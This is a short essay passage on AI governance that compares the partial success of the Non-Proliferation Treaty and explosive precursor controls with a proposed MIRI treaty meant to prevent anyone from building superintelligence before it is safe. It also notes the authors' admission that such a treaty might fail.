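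The older controls could be worthwhile without working every time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is widely seen as a success although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built nuclear weapons outside it, and precursor rules are worth having even if they stop only some bombers. MIRI's proposed treaty would need to do much better, because it is meant to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence even once before it is safe. No control on explosives or aircraft has come close to that. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement might fail, and that leaders who suspected a hidden project might have to choose between living with the suspicion and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.
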